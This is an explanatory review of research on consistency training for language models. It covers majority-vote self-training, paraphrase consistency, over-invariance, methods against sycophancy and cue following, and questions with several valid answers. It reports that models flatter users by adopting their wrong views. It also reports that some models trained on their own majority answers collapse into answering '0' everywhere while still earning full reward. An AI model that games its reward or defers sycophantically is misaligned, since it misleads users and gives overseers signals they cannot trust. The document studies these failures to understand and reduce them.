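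The other explanation is that correct answers are easier to reproduce than invented ones, so rewarding agreement favours correct answers. This holds for questions where the model's wrong answers vary, but, as with voting, it fails where the model mostly gives the same wrong answer. If questions with varied wrong answers were much more common, consistency training alone should have clearly improved accuracy. Instead, relaxed match rose by one point on TriviaQA, and Llama's judged accuracy on long answers changed little.

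Ordinary training on the task explains a large part of the improvement on short answers. On MuSiQue, where relaxed match rose most, fine-tuning on paraphrases with their correct answers did nearly as well as Con-RAG. It scored 23% against Con-RAG's 25% for Llama, and 27% against 28% for Qwen. The comparison is less clear on TriviaQA, where the same fine-tuning lowered Llama's relaxed match from 74% to 29%. The paper attributes the drop to fine-tuning penalising every form of an answer except the reference, but a model trained to copy the reference form should at least score well on that form. The run may have gone wrong, which would make it a poor baseline.

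On MuSiQue, training also increased agreement on wrong answers. If Llama was about as accurate on the paraphrases as on the original questions, at least 47% of its pairs of answers after training agreed on an answer that the test counted as wrong, compared with at least 37% before. The paper accepts that its method can make wrong answers uniform, but argues that consistent errors are still better than unpredictable ones.

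## What happens when the model's own majority answer is treated as correct?

Developers who don't know the correct answers can use the model's most common answer instead. They collect several answers to a question, use the most common one as the label, train the model to give it, and repeat with the updated model. Researchers usually call this majority voting, although the label only needs more votes than any other answer. Training on the result, unlike voting alone, changes the answers that go into the next vote, so errors can build up.

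The votes can come from different wordings or from repeated samples of one wording. If each wording has its own vote, the majority answer may be "Canberra" for one and "Sydney" for another, and training then reinforces the disagreement. Pooling the votes across wordings gives every paraphrase the same label.

### How a wrong leading answer gains ground

Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 40% of its answers, Canberra in 35% and other cities in 25%. The label is then "Sydney". Assume that each round of training doubles the odds of the labelled answer, and that the other answers keep their relative shares. The odds of "Sydney" start at 2 to 3 and rise to 4 to 3, 8 to 3 and so on:

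| Round | Sydney | Canberra | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 4 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

A majority vote would have returned "Sydney" even before training, but training also removes evidence against that answer. Before training, ten sampled answers had a 99% chance of including "Canberra" at least once. After four rounds, the chance is 40%. If "Canberra" had started with a 40% share of the answers, by the same arithmetic training would have raised accuracy to 91%.

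*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let y* be its most probable answer. The model samples n answers, and each one earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. As training maximises the expected reward, π(y*|x) converges to 1, so the model becomes certain of y* even if y* is wrong.

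The proof treats the model as a table with a separate adjustable score for every answer to every question, so training on one question can't affect another. It also assumes a negligible KL penalty and infinitely small training steps, which average out the randomness of individual votes. Under these conditions, the model ends up giving each question the answer it initially gave most often, so its final accuracy matches that of a single majority vote over many samples from the original model.

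### Gains without correct answers

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) use the model's most common answer across variations of a prompt as the training target. One part of their loss trains the model to give that answer under every variation. The other part pulls the model's internal representations of variations that produce a different answer, or the same answer with low confidence, towards its representations of variations that produce the most common answer with high confidence.

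Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 prompt variations each. They trained the model without giving it the correct answers, and on average agreement rose by 11.62% and mean F1 by 8.94%. It is unclear from the abstract whether these are percentage points or relative changes; a starting F1 of 60 would rise to 68.9 in the first case and 65.4 in the second. Either measure could also have fallen on some datasets despite the average gain. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 and agreement improved for most but not all pairs of datasets.

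If training brings the weaker wordings up to the level of the vote, we would expect mean F1 to rise. In other results, the trained model does better than its original vote. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL; Zuo et al., 2025) rewards sampled answers that match the plurality. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites TTRL's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and after training even single answers were more accurate on average than the original vote. That would be impossible if training on one question couldn't affect the answers to others.

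TTRL can also raise accuracy about as much as training on correct answers. In a comparison by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.6% to 67.8%, against 67.4% for a standard algorithm with correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.0% with majority votes and to 51.8% with correct answers. But they also found that performance under majority voting collapses as training continues, so the result depends on when the developer stops training.

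### When every answer becomes "0"

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, document an extreme collapse. They trained several small models on 1,024 questions each, with labels from a vote over 16 sampled answers. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first and then collapsed after about 500 steps. (An appendix attributes a similar collapse to the 1.5B model.)

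By step 846, the 3B model was giving the final answer "0" to unrelated problems. In a problem about preparing a sucrose solution, its working contained the correct mass, 68.4 grams. In another about the maximum speed of a wheel, its working contained the correct formula. The model still answered "0" to both, and because all the sampled answers agreed, it received the maximum reward of 1.0.

The reward does not move a model out of this state, because when all the answers to a question earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the votes no longer change the model.

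The proposition about separate tables can't easily explain this collapse, because "0" is unlikely to have been the model's most common answer to the sucrose problem. Training on questions where "0" was a common answer probably made the model more likely to answer "0" on all questions.

According to Wilson and colleagues, Shafayat and colleagues' *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also reports early gains followed by collapse. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose.

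In the main experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved when trained on their own majority answers. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, but only after the researchers fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The gains were largest when they first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. A model seems to need fairly sound reasoning before its majority answers are useful for training.

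Wrong labels alone probably don't explain the collapse. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues labelled some questions with the model's most common wrong answer and kept those labels fixed. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of questions mislabelled this way, although Llama models got worse at 50% and above. Unlike fresh votes, fixed labels can't drift as the model changes. The comparison isn't exact, because the remaining 30% of labels were correct and could have prevented a collapse.

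Zhang, Yao and colleagues had already used "0" as an example of an answer that could exploit majority voting. Their alternative, CoVo, rewards a final answer that the earlier reasoning steps point to. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model's final answer was the most likely candidate at 82% of intermediate steps when it was correct, and at 24% when it was wrong. This reward could penalise an answer of "0" that follows working towards 68.4 grams. But the competing candidates come from the model's other sampled responses, so there is no other answer to compare once every response gives "0".

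### Taking the label from another wording

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses paraphrases to make collapse harder. The model answers an original question and a rephrased version several times each, and the most common answer to each version becomes the label for the other.

Suppose the model answers "Sydney" to the original in 62.5% of samples and "Canberra" in the rest, but answers "Canberra" to the rephrased version in 75%. With separate votes, training would make each wording more certain of its own answer. With exchanged labels, it pushes the original towards "Canberra" and the rephrased version towards "Sydney". If each round again doubles the odds of the label, the share of "Canberra" changes as follows:

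| Round | Original | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 75.0% |

After one round, "Canberra" leads under both wordings, and both labels reinforce it from then on. It prevails because its initial lead was larger than that of "Sydney". This helps if answers with larger leads are more often correct, but "Sydney" could equally have had the larger lead.

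If the model's majority answer is "Sydney" under both wordings from the start, the two labels are the same and exchanging them changes nothing. A model that answers "0" to everything also still gets the full reward, though that state is harder to reach because an answer has to become common under both wordings before the two reinforce each other. The paper notes that the labels still come from the model being trained and may depend on the quality of the rephrasing.

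A second version of the method takes the labels from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the model. After each step,

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model,

where the sum applies to the models' parameters. With α = 0.99, for example, the teacher closes about 63% of the gap to a fixed model in 100 steps. A sudden shift towards "0" would therefore not affect the labels at once. If the shift lasts, the teacher eventually follows. Keeping the labels fixed would prevent this, but Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes from the untrained model gave a much weaker push in the right direction than fresh ones, even though they were nearly as accurate.

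The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on mathematics. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions.

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Vote on the same wording | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Vote on the other wording | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
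| Teacher's vote | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Teacher's vote on the other wording | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

Exchanging labels does better than ordinary voting on three of the four sets, but the differences are small. The 1.4-point difference on MATH-500 is seven questions. The large gains on GSM8K probably come mostly from the form of the answers, because a model that solves 72% of competition problems should solve more than 28% of school problems.

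The stronger claim for the method is that its training is stable. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report training curves with no collapse, unlike those of other methods that learn from a model's own outputs. The curves don't show whether longer runs would also avoid collapse.

### Why wrong votes can still push in a useful direction

Wilson and colleagues explain how a model can improve even when many of its labels are wrong. Training adds up the changes computed from each question in a batch and applies the sum to parameters that all questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong labels do damage mainly when many of them push the model the same way.

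For example, a model that confuses capitals with largest cities might give Sydney as the capital of Australia, Istanbul as the capital of Turkey and Toronto as the capital of Canada. Training on these three wrong labels strengthens the same habit, whereas training on three unrelated arithmetic errors would push the model in different directions, and the effects would largely cancel out.

The mathematics treats each question's contribution as a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. For B vectors of typical length s,

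(length of the sum)² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ),

where ρ measures how well the vectors align on average. If ρ is zero, the sum grows with the square root of B. If ρ is positive, the sum eventually grows in proportion to B.

For questions that Qwen3-4B-Base mostly answered correctly, Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of about 0.022 with correct labels. Suppose that 30% of labels are wrong, and that each adds an error as long as a correct contribution but at right angles to the correct update. The size of the total error relative to the correct update is then:

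| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Shared errors (ρ = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors, but shared errors never fall below 0.30 in this example.

In practice, the errors from wrong votes looked unrelated, with an alignment between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. On all five models tested, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct answers, within the margin of error.

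In a further experiment, the researchers changed the pattern of the reward errors but kept their number about the same. When they reversed a random 20% of correct rewards, the average update still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine of 1.01 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle; sampling error can push the estimate above 1). When they instead reversed a similar share by a common rule, targeting the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed about 31% by this rule, the cosine was negative, which means the update pointed away from the right direction.

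Training on votes also corrected some wrong plurality answers on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong plurality answer before training. After 20 steps, 13 of these had a correct plurality answer, about three times as many as drawing new samples would produce.

Correct answers were still the better training signal. Across all of MATH-500, training on the model's own plurality answers raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for training on correct answers. The accuracy of the plurality answer among 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. Most of the benefit of training on plurality answers therefore came from the model giving its plurality answer more reliably.

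The evidence from training is limited to one Qwen model and 20 steps, far fewer than the 500 after which Rahman and colleagues saw a collapse. Qwen models can also improve with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

### When a question locks into an answer

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study which answer a model settles on for a given question. They trained small models on multiple-choice questions with ten options and counted a question as locked in when one option reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they continued to train on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 locked-in questions changed its leading answer.

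Which answer the model ends up favoring depends on chance, because each training step uses only a few sampled answers. If the model is slightly more likely to answer "Sydney" than "Canberra", a sample of eight may still contain more "Canberra" answers. Training then rewards "Canberra", which may become the more likely answer. Once either answer is much more likely than the other, such reversals become rare.

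Hwang and colleagues derive the probability of a reversal for a model with a separate score for each answer. Let d be the natural logarithm of the leading answer's probability divided by the runner-up's. Let η be the size of the training steps and σ a constant that measures the noise in the votes. For small steps and a close race,

P(the runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > d/(σ√η)),

where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution.

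In one of their simulations, with eight votes per step, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the formula, doubling d would reduce this to about 15%, and halving the step size would reduce it to about 23%. With infinitely small steps, the initial leader would always win, as in the proposition by Zhang, Yao and colleagues.

The formula works poorly for real networks, where a change to one option's score also affects the others. As the eight trailing options lose probability, they can lower one of the two leaders more than the other. The simple formula fits the results only with steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones.

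They therefore measured these side effects before training and used the measurements to simulate the race. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards, although its probabilities were not always well calibrated.

None of this depends on which answer is correct. A reversal would help on 113 of the 500 questions chosen for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was correct, but it does harm wherever the leading answer is correct. Hwang and colleagues suggest that developers use the forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still open and save their limited correct labels for those.

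### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two papers predict different things under different conditions:

| | Wilson and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Direction of the average update | Final answer to each question |
| Questions per step | 256, from a pool of about 29,000 | 1, or a fixed set of 2 to 64 |
| Answers | Worked solutions to maths problems | A single letter |
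| Wrong leading answer | Training on other questions may correct it | Usually locks in, unless the race is close |

These findings are compatible because an update can improve the model's answers to most questions while locking in wrong answers to others, as the 53 uncorrected problems suggest. How often the model trains on each question probably matters too. Hwang and colleagues trained on the same questions at every step, so even small changes could add up. Wilson and colleagues drew their batches from a large pool, and warn that errors may accumulate when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions. This may have happened to Qwen2.5-3B. If each step used 64 questions, the batch size in Rahman and colleagues' smallest experiments, the model had gone through its 1,024 questions about 31 times by step 500.

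Under both accounts, training on some questions can also worsen the answers to others. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the initially most common answer won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone. Questions whose answers became fixed early pushed the others towards the same letters. Larger batches can't remove shared errors such as a push towards "B" or "0" regardless of the question.

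The two accounts differ on whether to keep training when a model sees a large, varied set of questions many times. If wrong votes continue to cancel out, more training should correct more of the wrong plurality answers. If the model's answers become fixed early, more training only makes it more certain of the wrong ones. Neither paper tested this case.

Paraphrase training may be closer to the unfavourable case, because it repeats each question in several wordings. If the model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, ten wordings of the question will probably produce ten related errors that don't cancel out. A batch of 256 prompts with ten wordings per question contains only about 26 different questions. Developers can reduce this risk by spreading the wordings of a question over different batches, but the model still trains on the same question repeatedly.

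## Does training for uniformity make a model ignore wording that matters?

Consistency losses and rewards don't penalise a model for carrying an answer over to a slightly different question. A sound model must keep its answer when only the wording changes, but change it when a new meaning requires a different answer. Failing to make that change is called over-invariance.

The shop's return policy shows why both tests are necessary:

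| | "How long do I have to return this?" | "How long do I have to send this back?" | "How long do I have to return this for a full refund?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Accurate model | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Over-invariant model | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Unstable model | 60 days | 30 days | 30 days |

The over-invariant model does as well as the accurate one on the original question and its paraphrase. The two differ only on the minimally edited question, which adds four words. Testers still need the paraphrase to detect the unstable model, which, like the accurate one, answers the edited question correctly.

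Over-invariance is hard to see in average accuracy. If 3% of customers ask about full refunds, a model that gets all of them wrong loses 3 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance in Sadanandan and Behzadan's test of 158 questions. Checking whether answers to different questions are becoming more alike may also miss the problem, because the model still gives different answers to questions on different topics.

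### Image classifiers that were too stable

The idea comes from image classification. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues replaced the content that determined an image's class while leaving the network's internal activations unchanged. They attributed this partly to the standard training loss, which doesn't push a network to use every feature relevant to the answer.

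In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied image classifiers designed to keep the same output under any sufficiently small change to the pixels. They found changes within that limit that made people assign the image to a different class, while the classifiers kept their original answer. Defences against meaningless changes reduced accuracy on these changed images. Like a semantic cache's similarity threshold, the limit on pixel changes grouped inputs that had different correct answers.

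### Yes/no questions whose answer should reverse

Replacing a word in a yes/no question with its opposite usually reverses the correct answer. If the answer to "Is the shop open on Sundays?" is yes, the answer to "Is the shop closed on Sundays?" should be no. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, but it would count as stable under an ordinary flip rate.

*Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) tested open and commercial models on yes/no questions reworded in four ways: with synonyms, antonyms, expressions that seek agreement, and stronger versions of those expressions. Many models answered "yes" more often to the agreement-seeking versions, and antonyms made their answers especially inconsistent. Some of these tendencies were already present before the models' final stages of training, which did not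 fully remove them. An earlier version, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), reports that putting a few solved examples in the prompt reduced the effect.

A preference for one word can also stop a model from reversing its answer when the question is reversed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models either whether they agreed with an answer or whether they disagreed with it. "No" means rejection in the first version and acceptance in the second, but in English the models leaned towards "no" in both.

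Some negations are ambiguous. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests models with questions about whether a conclusion is correct and whether it is incorrect, which should get opposite answers. It also uses the form "Is it not correct that...?", which can be read as a request to confirm that the conclusion is correct, so a model that answers yes may have interpreted the question correctly.

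Models differ in how they react to a leading question. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) found that framing shifted the verdicts of all 14 models it tested as judges, with Llama models tending to agree with the framed statement and OpenAI's GPT models tending to reject it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on statements that ended in "right?" or "maybe?". In one version of the test, 103 of them agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", and the average difference across all models was 27 points. For 35 models, "right?" produced significantly less agreement than a neutral question. Claude Fable 5 agreed less when the user sounded more confident. Compared with the neutral question, its agreement was 32 points lower with "right?" and 14 points higher with "maybe?".

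### Training a model to disregard the user's opinion

A sycophantic model adopts a user's view even when the view is wrong. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat this as a consistency problem. They pair a clean prompt, which contains only a question, with a wrapped prompt, in which the user also states a preference for a wrong answer. The model learns to respond to the wrapped prompt as it responds to the clean one.

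Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the training target for the wrapped prompt. This requires no answer key, but it also trains the model to repeat any mistake in that answer.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt. Its loss is

L_ACT = the average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖² over layers and positions,

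where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the model before training. The average covers only the stretch of text with which both prompts end, so it leaves out the user's opinion. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers copied the clean activations directly into Gemma 2 2B while it read wrapped prompts. This raised the share of questions on which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

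The table shows how often each trained model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and how accurate it was when the user expressed no opinion.

| Model | Avoids wrong answer, before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy, before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
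| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both methods made the four Gemma models 10 to 15 points better at avoiding the wrong answer, mostly without lowering accuracy. ACT lowered accuracy in two models by more than the margin of error. It made Gemini 0.7 points better at avoiding the wrong answer but lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

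The quality of the target answers matters more than either difference. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy to 66.4%.

The user's suggestion was wrong in every training pair and every test of deference. A model that rejected all suggestions, including correct ones, would therefore have scored perfectly on those tests. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much information.

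### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether trained models still follow correct suggestions. They define a cue as text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I believe the answer is B". They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was correct for 239 questions.

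They also tested two methods besides BCT and ACT. AttCT matches the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each part of the question. RMCT trains the model with reinforcement learning to choose the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. On questions that the original models answered correctly without a cue, Gemma followed a wrong suggestion 49% of the time and Llama 56%. Training reduced this to 9–26% for Gemma and 4–35% for Llama. Accuracy without a cue fell by at most 5 points.

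The researchers then took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They compared how often it followed a correct suggestion and a wrong one on the same questions, with the cue before the answer options:

| Model and method | Follows a correct cue | Follows a wrong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
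| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This comparison is a strict test, because the models often lacked the knowledge to tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one. A model could still use cues sensibly by keeping its own answer when it can answer correctly without the cue and relying on the cue when it can't.

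Gupta and colleagues also looked for this pattern. They compared how much each method reduced the following of wrong cues on questions the model could answer with how much it reduced the following of correct cues on questions the model couldn't. They would have called a method selective if it reduced the following of wrong cues by at least 5 points and of correct cues by at most half as much. No method did. The following of correct cues fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the following of wrong cues, except with BCT on Llama, where it fell by 15 points and the following of wrong cues fell by only 4. The researchers had predicted that every method would reduce the following of correct cues, but they had not planned these comparisons.

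The models are small and answered with a single letter without reasoning first, so larger models that reason might behave differently. However, Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tang and Khanna in which two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters were trained towards a target equivalent to BCT's. Those models also agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

### How often does the user have to be right?

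The harm from ignoring suggestions depends on how good they are. For cues before the answer options, ACT reduced Llama's following of wrong cues from 39% to about 8% on questions it could answer, and of correct cues from 66% to 18% on questions it couldn't. Suppose it answers 55 of 100 questions correctly without a cue, and that cues have no other effects. The expected number of correct answers is then:

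| Suggestions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 34 | 51 |
| All correct | 85 | 63 |

Training adds 17 correct answers if all the suggestions are wrong and removes 22 if all are correct, so it lowers accuracy once more than about 44% of suggestions are correct. Only 20% were correct in the training data, less than the 25% expected from picking at random among four options, so a model could ignore them there without losing accuracy.

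A model can do better by weighing the suggestion against its own confidence. Suppose the model gives answer a probability p(a), the user is right with probability r, and there are K options. Bayes' rule multiplies p(a) by r for the suggested option and by (1 − r)/(K − 1) for each other option, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if r is 0.8, there are four options, and the user suggests B, a model that gives C 50% and B 20% should raise B to 75% and switch. A model that gives C 90% and B 5% should raise B only to 39% and keep C.

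Gupta and colleagues trained models on answers drawn from this rule, but the models still didn't become selective about which cues they followed. On Gemma, the rate of following correct cues fell by 28 points and the rate of following wrong cues fell by 19, compared with 38 and 30 under ordinary BCT. The new targets mostly weakened the effect of training on both kinds of cue.

### Corrections that a model should accept

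An opinion without reasons is weak evidence, so ignoring it may be defensible. But a correction can contain new information, as when a user adds that the patient has only one kidney. The main tests by Gupta and colleagues used suggestions without reasons, so they don't show whether consistency training makes models ignore corrections like this.

Other work suggests that training a model to resist persuasion can also make it resist good reasons. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. Ma and colleagues (2026) reported that suppressing sycophancy can also stop models from updating their answers when a user gives good reasons. Sinha's benchmark SycoBench-600 (2026) therefore scores assistants on both accepting valid corrections and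 rejecting wrong ones.

A model that resists opinions can still be swayed by bad arguments. BCT made both models more likely to choose a wrong option when the prompt contained an argument for it. The rate rose from 74% to 82% for Gemma and from 51% to 74% for Llama.

### Ignoring a place in the prompt

The effect of training depended heavily on where in the prompt an unsupported opinion appeared, which it shouldn't if the models had learned to disregard such opinions. ACT removed 93% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong opinions when the opinion came before the question, as in training, but only 7% when it came at the end of the prompt. BCT removed 72% of the tendency when the opinion came at the start, but increased it by about a fifth when the opinion came at the end. RMCT on Llama depended least on position, removing 97% at the start and 62% at the end.

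RMCT also seemed to transfer well to new positions on Gemma, mostly because the trained model favored "D". It answered "D" to 54% of questions without a cue, and a model with that bias will seldom follow a suggestion of "B". At higher learning rates, RMCT made Gemma answer nearly every question with the same letter, much as MedGemma had collapsed to "Yes".

The researchers also examined a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. Resetting these few heads to their state without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the cue's effect but had not removed the mechanism behind it.

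### Training on edits that change the meaning

One remedy is to train on minimally edited questions alongside the paraphrases. For the shop, the developer would add the full-refund question with the answer "30 days". An over-invariant model that confidently answers "60 days" then incurs a high loss on that question. The training signal has to include the correct answer, because rewarding the model merely for giving a different answer would also reward "14 days".

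The clearest support comes from smaller text classifiers. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited reviews did badly on the other set, while those trained on both did well on both.

For language models, the evidence is mixed and comes from tests that add cues suggesting an answer, rather than tests that edit the question. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of BCT that used the answer key. It kept the model's own answer as the training target if that was correct, used the cued answer if only the cue was correct, and dropped questions where both were wrong. The training data therefore included both cues to resist and cues to follow. Gemma's rate of following cues still fell by 24 points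 for correct cues and 23 points for wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning may work better. According to Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2026) used cues that were correct half the time and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Their models still performed well when the cue was right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, to teach models when to accept persuasion. Preference optimization also worked in a 2026 benchmark by Yang and Yeung, while supervised training on the same targets did not. This may be because a pair of responses includes the mistake to avoid, while a correct answer alone doesn't indicate which part of the prompt should have determined it.

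Varying the training examples also has limits, because it can teach a model to ignore correct cues as well as wrong ones. When the researchers placed the training cues at four different positions, BCT removed 93% of Gemma's tendency to follow wrong cues at the end of the prompt, up from 18%. But the rate at which Gemma followed correct cues fell by 67 points, and its accuracy without any cue fell from 45% before training to 37%.

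Edited questions can be mislabelled, just as paraphrases can. If a shop always refunds the full price, adding "for a full refund" to a question doesn't change the answer. A developer who labels the edited question with a different answer teaches the model to react to words that don't matter.

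## What should stay the same when a question has several valid answers?

Unlike the questions about the shop's return policy, many questions have several correct answers, so a model can answer two paraphrases differently and be right both times. It can also give the same valid answer to every wording and never mention the others. What should stay the same across wordings depends on why the question has more than one answer.

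### Four kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | What should stay the same across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | What is the capital of Georgia? | Both answers with their conditions (Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state), or a question about which one the user means |
| The answer is a list | Who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2011? | The complete list |
| Good sources conflict | How many people died in the 1918 influenza pandemic? | The range of estimates and the support for each |
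| Open request | How should I organise my desk? | The facts and any essential warnings, but not the choice of suggestions |

Research on the first kind goes back to Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), who in *AmbigQA* asked models to find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question to fit each one. Their dataset, AmbigNQ, covers 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches. They found that over half of NQ-Open's questions were ambiguous. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024) gives an example from the dataset: "Where is the telephone area code 571 located?" The answer could be counties, cities or a general area.

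How common ambiguity is depends on the definition. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "Where is the Colosseum?" is therefore not ambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. The area code question probably isn't either. When they relabelled 1,679 AmbigNQ questions, only 414 (25%) were ambiguous. *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (2024) counted 121 questions with more than one factual answer among 1,000 sampled at random from the same dataset. The samples and definitions differ, so we can't tell from these figures how often users ask ambiguous questions.

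Questions on which sources conflict need different treatment from ambiguous ones. Published estimates of deaths in the 1918 pandemic run from about 17 million to 100 million, and at most one of them can be right. Everyone who asks for the death toll means the same thing, so asking users to clarify would not help, even though the definition used by Lee and colleagues would make the question ambiguous if each estimate counted as a valid answer. The model should give the range and explain that many countries kept poor records.

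### Telling the cases apart automatically

A developer who wants to treat these questions differently needs a way to recognise them. Lee and colleagues built a system for this called ARCHIVE. A small classifier first picks out malformed or incomplete questions, such as "what is the". For the rest, a language model writes candidate answers, and an entailment model labels each pair of answers as entailing, neutral or contradictory. "Rome" entails "Italy", two tips for organising a desk are neutral, and "Tbilisi" contradicts "Atlanta". A second classifier uses the question and all these labels to decide whether the question is ambiguous, open, or answered by a single fact or bounded set.

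The language model sometimes produces a false answer, which contradicts all the valid ones. In a grid comparing ten answers with each other, this fills one row and one column with contradictions, while real ambiguity spreads them more widely. Lee and colleagues trained the classifier to give the same verdict before and after they inserted a false answer. This could make it miss some real ambiguity. If the model writes "Tbilisi" far more often than "Atlanta", the grid may contain nine copies of "Tbilisi" and one of "Atlanta", which then looks like a false answer.

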